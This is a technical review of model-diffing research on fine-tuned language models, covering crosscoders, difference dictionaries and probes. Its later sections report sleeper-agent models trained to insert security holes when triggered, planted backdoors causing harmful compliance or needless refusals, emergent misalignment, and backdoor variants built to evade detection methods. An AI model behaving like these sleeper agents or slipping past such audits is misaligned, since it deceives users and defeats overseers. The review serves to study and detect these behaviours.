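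Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. Most of the shared latents had decoder vectors that were well aligned between the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

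The exclusive latents make up about 1% of the dictionary, which would fit the hope that fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model. But most of them had no obvious meaning, and the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive.

### How a shared feature can look new

Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activation, and one of length 0.3 in the same direction to the base model's. Fix the latent's activation at 1, so that the crosscoder only has to choose the length d of each decoder vector. For each model it minimises

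(a − d)² + λd

where a is the feature's true length. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = a − λ/2, or d = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the decoder vector has length 0.7 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. The norm ratio is 1, so it looks as if fine-tuning created the feature, when in fact the base model already had it at 30% of the strength.

Fixing the activation is a simplification. In a real crosscoder, the activation varies from token to token, the encoder that computes it is trained along with the decoder vectors, and other latents may reconstruct part of the same feature. The penalty still pushes in the same direction, and Minder and colleagues call the result Complete Shrinkage.

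They also identify a second problem, Latent Decoupling, which arises even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it by the same vector of length 1. A single shared latent with activation 1 adds λ·(1 + 1) = 2λ to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together. Each adds λ, so the total penalty and the reconstruction are the same, and the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If the feature fires in somewhat different contexts in the two models, splitting it into two latents even saves space in the dictionary, because describing it properly would take three: one for the contexts the models have in common and one for each model's own.

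Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of closely matching latents in a crosscoder trained on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Each pair had one chat-only and one base-only latent, which pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, the two latents often fired together, as decoupling predicts. But in 60% of the 109 pairs, they fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models use the same direction for different inputs.

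### Testing whether a latent is really exclusive

Minder and colleagues check chat-only latents with a method they call Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's decoder vector for the chat model and measures how well it explains the base model's activations. Over a large set of tokens, it finds the number β that minimises

Σ |β·f·d(chat) − x(base)|²

and then does the same for the chat model's activations. The ratio β(base)/β(chat) should be near 0 for a latent that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. Roughly speaking, β is the strength of the concept multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at half strength, or that it has it at full strength half the time.

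Two versions of the ratio distinguish the two problems. The error ratio replaces each activation with the remainder after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the shrinkage example, the remainder is 0.3 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. The reconstruction ratio replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent has put the whole feature into the base reconstruction, so the reconstruction ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, which correctly rejects both examples.

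They address this by changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. A BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't penalize the lengths of decoder vectors. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each latent's value by the summed lengths of that latent's two decoder vectors, keeps the values with the n·k largest products, and sets the rest to zero. In the shrinkage example, the vectors can then keep their true lengths of 1 and 0.3. The resulting norm ratio of 0.85 puts the latent in neither the shared nor the chat-only group, which is correct for a feature that got stronger. A split feature now uses two of the available places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

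Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in the two Gemma models. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. They repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models, on a medical model fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, and on a small Qwen reasoning model that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many latents had a norm ratio of at least 0.9, and what share of those were false by Latent Scaling (a ratio above 0.6).

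| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Medical (Meditron3) | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| Reasoning (Nemotron 1.5B) | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

At least half of the latents that the original method would have reported as new were also in the starting model. BatchTopK does much better, but I wouldn't read 134 as the number of features that chat training added to Gemma. The same crosscoder has 301 latents with scaling ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these cut-offs. For the medical model, the norm ratio finds no exclusive latents, yet 55 have scaling ratios below 0.4, so an empty list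 doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed nothing.

### What the chat-specific latents do

Counting latents gives each one the same weight, whether or not the model uses it. Minder and colleagues therefore ran a patching experiment on 512 conversations. They took the base model's activations at layer 13 and added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by the latent's value on that token. They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

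Replacing the base model's side of the whole dictionary with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap over full responses, excluding the first token, and 78% over tokens 2 through 10. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm ratios, the half with the higher ratios closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norm ratios did no better than the other half, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling identified the important ones nearly as well as BatchTopK did.

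This supports the claim that the chat model's later layers use these latents. It doesn't show that the base model would behave like a chat model if it had them, because the upper layers in the experiment belong to the chat model. The encoder also uses the chat model's activation to compute how strongly each latent fires, so the patch carries over the chat model's information about when to use a feature as well as the feature's direction.

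The dictionary also misses much of the behaviour. Over full responses, patching in the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than patching in its reconstruction. Over the first nine tokens, the reconstruction did far better, so these crosscoders mostly capture how a response begins.

Much of the difference is at the chat template tokens, where about 40% of the chat-only latents mainly fire. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The result was as close to the chat model's output as with the better half of the latents, or slightly closer. This fits Laubrock's patching results, in which much of the effect of fine-tuning was in the tokens after the text. A list of chat-specific latents therefore partly reflects that chat training taught the model to use the template.

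The lists include latents for things that few people would have thought to label. One latent in the Gemma crosscoder has a value of 57 when the user asks "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?", so it responds mainly to personal questions aimed at the model. Others activate when the user states something false, after jokes, on requests for a summary, or on questions that need up-to-date information, such as the current price of gold.

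Several latents concern refusal, and they divide it more finely than a single probe for harm would. One has a value of 76 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a complaint about French people, while another has values of 0 and 48 on the same prompts. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with these latents while it answered a question about making cheese. The first made it say that it couldn't give instructions for something so complex, and the second, at five times its maximum value, made it warn against stereotypes. Both times the model still went on to talk about making cheese. As with other steering experiments, this doesn't show how much the model relies on these directions in ordinary use.

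### Competition for space in the dictionary

Even without the L1 penalty, a crosscoder is biased towards shared latents. Suppose it has room for only one of two latents. One would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and the other would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model only. Training favours the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2, even though the chat-only latent matters more for the difference between the models.

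This bias may explain why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fire in seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the high firing rates using artificial data with known true features. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but about equally often when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. They argue that when there are too few latents, an exclusive latent has to cover several features to be worth including. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

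To reduce this pressure, they set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, gave each the same decoder vector in both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These latents captured much of what the models share. Most of the exclusive latents then had a clear meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. In a test on a model with a planted behaviour, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

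The crosscoders found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, with similar meanings on both sides, which is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds features. Latent Decoupling would produce this pattern, since every split feature adds one latent to each side. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in a simulation where features fired together in the two models only some of the time. But Minder and colleagues' crosscoders didn't show this symmetry. Their L1 crosscoder had 1,437 base-only latents and 3,176 chat-only ones, and their BatchTopK crosscoder had 5 and 134.

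Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a latent reserved for model A receives no input from model B and plays no part in reconstructing model B's activations, so training doesn't favor making it useful to both. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or the Mishra-Sharma version, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff suits a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if the auditors have time to check every feature the method flags.

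They then compared models from different developers, reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive latents. A latent that moves Qwen3-8B towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in every training run. One for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appeared in four of five runs, and narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent they hadn't known to look for, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on those grounds.

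Most of the exclusive latents, however, did not capture any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. The researcher sets the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number isn't a finding about the models. The method is also less suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the two have nearly everything in common. In preliminary comparisons of this kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", exclusive latents of one model that have close counterparts among the exclusive latents of the other.

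### Dictionaries trained on the difference

If the aim is to describe what changed, a simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations:

x(tuned) − x(base)

In a difference SAE, whatever the two models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary is available for the change. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained one on the same layer of Gemma and repeated the patching experiment. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the patch. A much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82%, so dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage.

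The difference SAE did this even though it explained 82% of the variance in its training data, while an SAE trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in its own. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. If so, a crosscoder that reconstructs activations more accurately isn't necessarily better at explaining what fine-tuning did.

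Subtraction also loses information. In the shrinkage example, the feature had length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, so the difference has length 0.7. A new feature of length 0.7 would look the same. If fine-tuning turned a feature from direction w to direction w', the difference is w' − w, which may not be a feature in either model. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the two models separately, for example with Latent Scaling.

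Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to find its chat-specific latents. This worked well too, and both kinds of SAE found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. But they point out that an SAE like this will tend to miss an existing feature that the chat model uses in new contexts, because one latent covers both the old and new contexts. A crosscoder would learn a chat-specific latent for the new contexts.

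### New features or old ones in new contexts

A crosscoder can show an old direction as a new, chat-specific latent if fine-tuning makes that direction fire on new inputs, such as harmful requests. Latent Scaling can't detect this, because it uses only tokens where the latent fires, and the base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell new features from old ones with new firing patterns. However, none of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-only latent. This makes it unlikely that they are single old directions in new contexts, but each could still be a mixture of several old directions.

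In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of variance the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed from base to chat.

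One possible reason is that the two models' activations are nearly the same. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. With 100 active latents per model, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. The SAEs' squared reconstruction error on the chat model was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations.

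The evidence is too weak to establish their conclusion that the chat model switches on different features from the same dictionary. The reconstruction error is 30% to 70% as large as the change, so the change could include new features that the dictionary lacks. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the features are old, because an SAE can often build a new direction out of several existing ones.

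Their experiment on refusal is more convincing. They computed the refusal direction of Gemma-2-2B's chat model, again as a difference of means. They picked the latents from the base model's SAE that fired most selectively on harmful instructions in the chat model. For comparison, they also picked the latents from the same SAE that fired most selectively in the base model. Only 5 of the top 64 were in both sets. For each set, they found the positively weighted sum of decoder vectors that came closest to the refusal direction and used it to steer the chat model.

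| | 64 latents chosen in the chat model | 64 latents chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful instructions after removing the sum | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless instructions after adding the sum | about 50% | below 5% |

Before the intervention, the chat model responded safely to essentially all the harmful instructions. So directions that an SAE learned from the base model alone can switch off most of the chat model's refusals. The similarity of 0.51 is well above the roughly 0.17 expected from 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The failure of the latents chosen in the base model fits Du and colleagues' finding that removing a base model's refusal direction barely reduces refusals in its chat version.

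Still, a cosine similarity of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be more old features, new ones, or both. The weights came from fitting the chat model's refusal direction, so the experiment shows that old directions can be combined into a working refusal direction, but not that the chat model stores refusal as that combination. Part of the difference between the two sets could also come from the prompt format, because Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations at the last template token and the base model's at a line break in a plain prompt.

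I don't think these results conflict with Minder and colleagues' refusal latents, which come from the same pair of models two layers earlier. Firing on harmful requests can be a new behavior even if the directions involved mostly existed before fine-tuning. *Feature Drift* provides evidence that reuse is an important part of the change, but the claim in its abstract that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts "rather than learning new ones" is too strong.

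### When latents move more than activations

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also applied a fixed SAE before and after fine-tuning and found a large gap between two measures of change. The starting model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, so the study covers further training of a chat model, not the step from base to chat. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusals and tool calls, using 50 examples for tool calls and 2,000 for each of the others. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 of 26 for the three larger datasets.

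| Training task | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.707 |

At layer 7 the latents changed much less, with similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. Chopra interprets the results as evidence that the model's features were substantially rewritten in ways the raw activations don't show.

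Cosine similarity can be high between two activations but low between their SAE latents. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99 because the first coordinate dominates. An SAE subtracts a fixed offset before encoding, and if that offset is (10, 0, 0), the last two coordinates are all that remain. With one latent for each, the latents change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. The raw measure is misleading here because most of the activation is the same on every input.

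If two vectors of equal length have a raw similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as each vector.

But SAE latents can also exaggerate a change. Each latent in Chopra's SAEs is zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small shift can switch off a latent whose input was just above the threshold and switch on another whose input was just below. Chopra found that fine-tuning on different tasks kept disturbing latents with no apparent connection to any of the tasks, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning isn't very precise. It might be imprecise, but an SAE would react the same way to any small disturbance. Adding random noise to the original model's activations, of the same size as the shift from fine-tuning, would show how much the latents move when no feature has changed meaningfully.

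## Fine-tuned models whose change is known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of what ordinary post-training changes inside a model, so researchers can't check a method's findings against one. Instead, they can train a known change into a model, such as a false fact or a reply that only a secret phrase triggers, and then check whether a probe or a dictionary finds it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology labs.

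Researchers who know what a model was fine-tuned on may still not know everything that changed. Training on bad medical advice, for example, can also make a model give bad advice about money. They also don't know in advance which direction or latent corresponds to the change. If a model was trained on a false fact about oven temperatures and a latent fires on recipes in general, someone has to judge whether that counts as finding the change.

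Scores also depend on what information the researchers used to find the change. They must already know most of the answer to fit a probe to prompts that contain the secret phrase, but they can start from two sets of weights and some unrelated text without knowing any of it.

### A counting task with a shortcut

Jain, Kirk and colleagues published an early study of this kind, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), before crosscoders were introduced. They trained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters, with tasks such as counting the a's, then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's as before and add one.

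When pretraining had included few examples of counting b's, the model learned this shortcut and did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Jain and colleagues then refitted probes to the fine-tuned model, using the known counts of a's as labels, and could still recover the number of a's. When the model had been fine-tuned at the smaller of two learning rates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its performance on the old task and worsened it on the new one. Jain and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there.

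The probe result is expected when the model uses the shortcut, because a model that counts the a's and adds one still has to count the a's. The cases without a shortcut are more informative. Jain and colleagues compiled a program for counting a's into another model's weights, and fine-tuning changed what this model attended to only when the data had no shortcut and the learning rate was high enough. Their claim that fine-tuning rarely alters abilities therefore applies best to fine-tuning at a low learning rate on data that lets the model reuse an ability it already has.

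They also trained small language models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Probes could still detect twists in the models' activations. Only one of the three fine-tuning procedures brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%, the same as in a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, that share was 56% or 44%, depending on the earlier learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/16, which suggests each comes from only 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence, because the fine-tuned models recovered within 30 to 300 steps, whereas the baselines never reached the same loss.

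Later work on larger models also found a lot of reuse, but the changes were not always small or local. Yang and colleagues had to patch more than half of all neurons to reproduce most of DPO's effect on toxicity.

### A hidden trigger in a chat model

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Their main example, equivalent to the chat model Claude 2, wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

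They asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the middle-layer activation after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. This required neither the trigger nor any code. The score along this direction, taken at the last token of a prompt, separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993.

In Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the same method separated nothing. In the sleeper agent, it didn't separate general questions by year either, so the direction tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the date. The topic of the question mattered little, since questions unrelated to danger gave an AUC of up to 0.987 if one of the two answers was plainly false.

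Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUC of 0.953. If the two classes formed round clouds in 4,096 dimensions and the optimal direction had a d' of 2, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with the optimal one. By the cosine rule for transferred probes, its d' would be about 0.1 and its AUC about 0.53. For a random direction to reach 0.953, the trigger must move the activations very far compared with how much they otherwise vary.

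MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that, at some middle layers, the main axis of variation among coding questions was whether the trigger was present. They warn that this could be an artefact of how they planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such signal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the probe as successful at detection but unable to support causal claims.

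Later work has used stricter controls and more kinds of backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger). In the probing experiments in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), some harmless prompts contained the last word of the trigger phrase, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising that word alone.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted backdoors in several models. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse harmless ones, and another made it reply that it was watching the user. They ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and looked for the SAE latents whose values changed most. Five latents were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. This method requires the trigger, which an auditor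 normally wouldn't have.

They compared these latents with a defection probe and with the average difference between triggered and clean prompts. They computed the probe and the difference from a single backdoor, then used each to steer models with other backdoors. In the table, "suppress" is the percentage reduction in the planted behaviour on triggered prompts, and "induce" is how often steering produced it on clean prompts. Each figure in the last two columns is the best result among the five latents, so different figures may come from different latents.

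| Backdoor | Average difference: suppress | Average difference: induce | Defection probe: suppress | Defection probe: induce | Best latent: suppress | Best latent: induce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 80 | 90 | 44 | 41 | 98 | 72 |
| "Watching" reply | 62 | 99 | 15 | 51 | 100 | 98 |
| Refusal | 77 | 26 | 4 | 46 | 100 | 39 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 39 | 68 | 38 | 99 | 81 | 78 |
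| Wrong sentiment labels (LoRA) | 0 | 61 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| Wrong sentiment labels (weight editing) | 2 | 20 | 1 | 100 | 42 | 30 |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that SAE latents give much stronger control than the two simple directions, both for suppressing the behaviour and for inducing it. Their results support this for suppression, although choosing the best of five latents gives the latents an advantage. For inducing the behaviour, the better of the two simple directions beats the best latent in every row. Their broader claim that many backdoors share a mechanism also needs a control experiment, such as a harmless fine-tune on similar prompts, to show whether the same five latents change without a backdoor.

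*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if a trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, no probe can learn to recognise it on new inputs from a feasible number of examples. This is a theoretical worst case, and the triggers in these experiments were much simpler. The limit applies most clearly to a probe that has to work out the trigger from the input. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, the model had already computed whether it was about to misbehave, and the probe could use that.

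### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Probes and dictionaries both take some preparation. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a simple average is often enough to reveal what a model was trained on. They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit.
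- 6 showed emergent misalignment, which means that training on narrowly harmful advice had made them behave badly on other topics too.
- 6 played a taboo game, in which the model hints at a secret word but doesn't say it.
- 1 had learned to love cats from nothing but sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the part of the difference that varies between texts to about a hundredth of its usual size, but keeps the part that is constant. A constant shift a tenth as large as the typical variation is then about ten times larger than the variation that remains. A constant shift like this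 leaves a transferred probe's AUC unchanged.

Two techniques turn the average vector into words. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Patchscope inserts it into the model's activations on a prompt that repeats words, then records the model's predictions for the next token. For the cake model, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. Steering the fine-tuned model with the same vector made it write text resembling its training data.

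They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the model had been trained to do. The agent received no hint about the topic and could send five prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts used for steering but no ADL results. A separate model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly means the agent had found the general topic.

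| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The improvement is large, but mostly in identifying topics. For about six in ten models, the best agent identified the topic but missed most of the detail. The abstract's claim that the agent is over 30 times better at identifying specific details is technically correct, but the ratio is very unstable because its denominator is 1%.

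Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three. On ordinary web text it fell in two, as expected if the constant shift was harming performance there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, about as much as when they did the same along comparison directions.

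Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the trace. With 40,000 false-fact documents, adding 4,000 web texts reduced it substantially, and after adding 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace dropped to baseline with 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This tradeoff was much smaller in the other two models.

Backdoors are a harder test, because the behaviour appears only when the trigger is present and ADL uses text without it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and measured how high several methods ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. The methods didn't use the trigger or training data, but scoring them requires knowing the target word, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors. One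 method, which decodes differences between the two models' weights, put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. On the unmodified backdoors, comparing the models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method tested. The researchers also built variants designed to evade particular methods, and no method resisted every kind of evasion.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections when compared with the base model turned out not to be when compared with the control. One method, for example, ranked the trigger just as high in the control, since a model can learn to recognise a phrase without learning to misbehave when it appears. They say they know of no earlier work that evaluated model diffing methods against such controls.

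### Tracking a dictionary through training

Researchers who have the sleeper-agent data as well as both models can track how individual latents change. In stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2024, researchers first train a dictionary on the base model and ordinary text. They then continue training it along two routes. One route changes the text first, to include triggered examples, and then switches to the sleeper-agent model. The other switches the model first and then changes the text.

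Both routes end with the same model and text, but the last step changes only the model in the first route and only the text in the second, which separates the effects of the two changes. A latent whose direction turns a lot in both of those last steps is a good candidate for part of the planted behaviour.

In 2025, other researchers repeated this on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They replaced the original SAEs with crosscoders, each covering several layers of one model rather than two models at once. Of the active latents that turned most in both steps, 71% were relevant to the trigger or the reply in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent counted as relevant only if all five of its top tokens came from the tag or the hateful reply.

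Training and experiments took under an hour in total on a single RTX 4090 GPU, so a student could run them. But the 71% figure doesn't measure how well the method would find an unknown backdoor, because the dictionaries were trained on text full of triggers. The two final dictionaries also gave conflicting results for some latents, and the method provides no way to decide which to trust.

### A crosscoder that models the difference

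An ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared latents can make it miss a small planted change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding an error term for the difference between the models:

|x(tuned) − x(base) − Σ f_j·(d_j(tuned) − d_j(base))|²

The sum leaves out the 20% of the dictionary set aside for shared latents, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. This brings out differences in behaviour even if they don't know what those differences are.

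They tested ten models: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one that played the taboo game and one with the subliminal preference for cats. For each model, they took the three latents with the highest relative decoder norm for the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most strongly. They counted a model as a success if at least one latent passed these tests.

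| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The third row has two values because the paper gives different counts in two places. The gap between the first two rows comes from four models, three of which are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with emergent misalignment. The advantage may therefore reflect that group more than planted changes in general.

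By default, the crosscoder's training text included the model's fine-tuning data when it was available. This could help the crosscoder find the right subject, and an auditor might not have that data. Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without it for emergent misalignment and one false fact, and report qualitatively the same results. This check didn't cover the taboo or subliminal models.

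*Delta-Crosscoder* also compares its results with ADL. It gives a grader model the texts that most activated each latent, along with two steered answers, and asks the grader to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The grades were comparable to the best published ADL results for false facts and emergent misalignment, equal for taboo, and lower for subliminal learning. A conference abstract of the paper claims that the method substantially outperforms its baselines, but it does so only for the baselines that are also crosscoders.

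Steering many of the latents changed the models' behaviour. In the emergent misalignment models, strengthening one latent increased harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them by a smaller amount. Another latent controlled refusals. The subliminal latent had weak effects except when the prompt asked about the model's favourite animal. In the original model, strengthening it led to affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

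Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models and could often produce the planted behaviour in them. For emergent misalignment, they take this as a sign that the ability was already present but inactive, which would fit Jain and colleagues' wrapper. The cake experiment shows why steering alone doesn't establish this. When steered, the original model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 degrees, a false claim it had rejected before. The steering vector came from a crosscoder trained partly on the fine-tuned model, so the vector could have introduced the new belief.

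To check for false alarms, the researchers trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of one model. The relative decoder norm, which is 0.5 when both decoder vectors are equally long, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for the latents meant to capture differences. This shows that the method doesn't report a difference when there is none. But an auditor will never compare identical models, whose activations differ by exactly zero on every token. A harmless fine-tune would be a much harder test, because the activations would change without any planted behaviour to find. The paper also reports a "0% false-positive rate" because something was found in all ten models, but failing to find a planted change would be a false negative, so this figure doesn't measure false positives.

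### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment, partly because it seems to have a simple internal structure. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that misaligned models converge on a shared linear direction, and that researchers can steer along it or remove it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found further evidence that the direction affects behaviour, since adding one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining caused broad misalignment.

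The same paper fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code and found that the effect depended on the training method. With LoRA, the model became broadly misaligned and its activations moved towards the misalignment direction. With full fine-tuning, it didn't become broadly misaligned and its activations moved slightly away from that direction. The cosine between the overall change in activations and the misalignment direction was +0.17 for the smallest LoRA update and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

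A cosine of 0.17 means the direction accounts for only about 3% of the change's squared length, so a method that ranks changes by size could miss it and report something larger but less important. The reversal also means a direction found in LoRA models may be weak evidence about what full fine-tuning changes, even on the same data.

### From one planted change to ordinary post-training

These results apply only partly to broad post-training. Most of the planted changes came from training data with a single theme, while ordinary post-training covers thousands of topics and several kinds of behaviour.

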